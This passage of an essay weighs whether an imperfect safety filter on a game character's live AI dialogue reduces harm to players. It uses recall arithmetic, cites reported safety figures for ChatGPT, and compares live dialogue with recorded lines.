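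The case for an imperfect filter is strong when the problem is misjudged lines. If a filter stops 750 of 1,000 insults, players hear 250 instead of 1,000, and nobody is worse off than without the filter. Imperfect training helps in the same way. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses about emotional dependence rose from 50 to 97 percent. OpenAI put reliability in long, difficult conversations above 95 percent. OpenAI measured its own model, but the results make it hard to argue that long conversations inevitably defeat safeguards.

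A filter's overall recall can hide who still gets hurt. Suppose 900 of a week's 1,000 violations are stray insults to different players, and the other 100 occur in long conversations with ten distressed players. A filter that catches 95 percent of the stray insults but only 20 percent of the rest has an overall recall of 87.5 percent, yet the ten distressed players still hear 80 harmful replies between them. A studio should therefore measure recall separately for long conversations and for players who have shown signs of distress.

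The reply is weakest for Oda's lonely player, because there is no violation to catch. Even a filter that caught every violation would leave that player's evenings unchanged. Reducing the harm would mean changing how Oda talks about the player's absence, how much Oda remembers, or whether the player can have unscripted conversations with Oda at all.

Whether the filter reduces harm also depends on what the studio would have shipped without it. A live Oda is safer with a filter than without one, but the studio could ship the 200 recorded lines instead. If it uses the filter to justify live dialogue it would otherwise have left out, the fair comparison is with the recorded lines, which may well do less harm.
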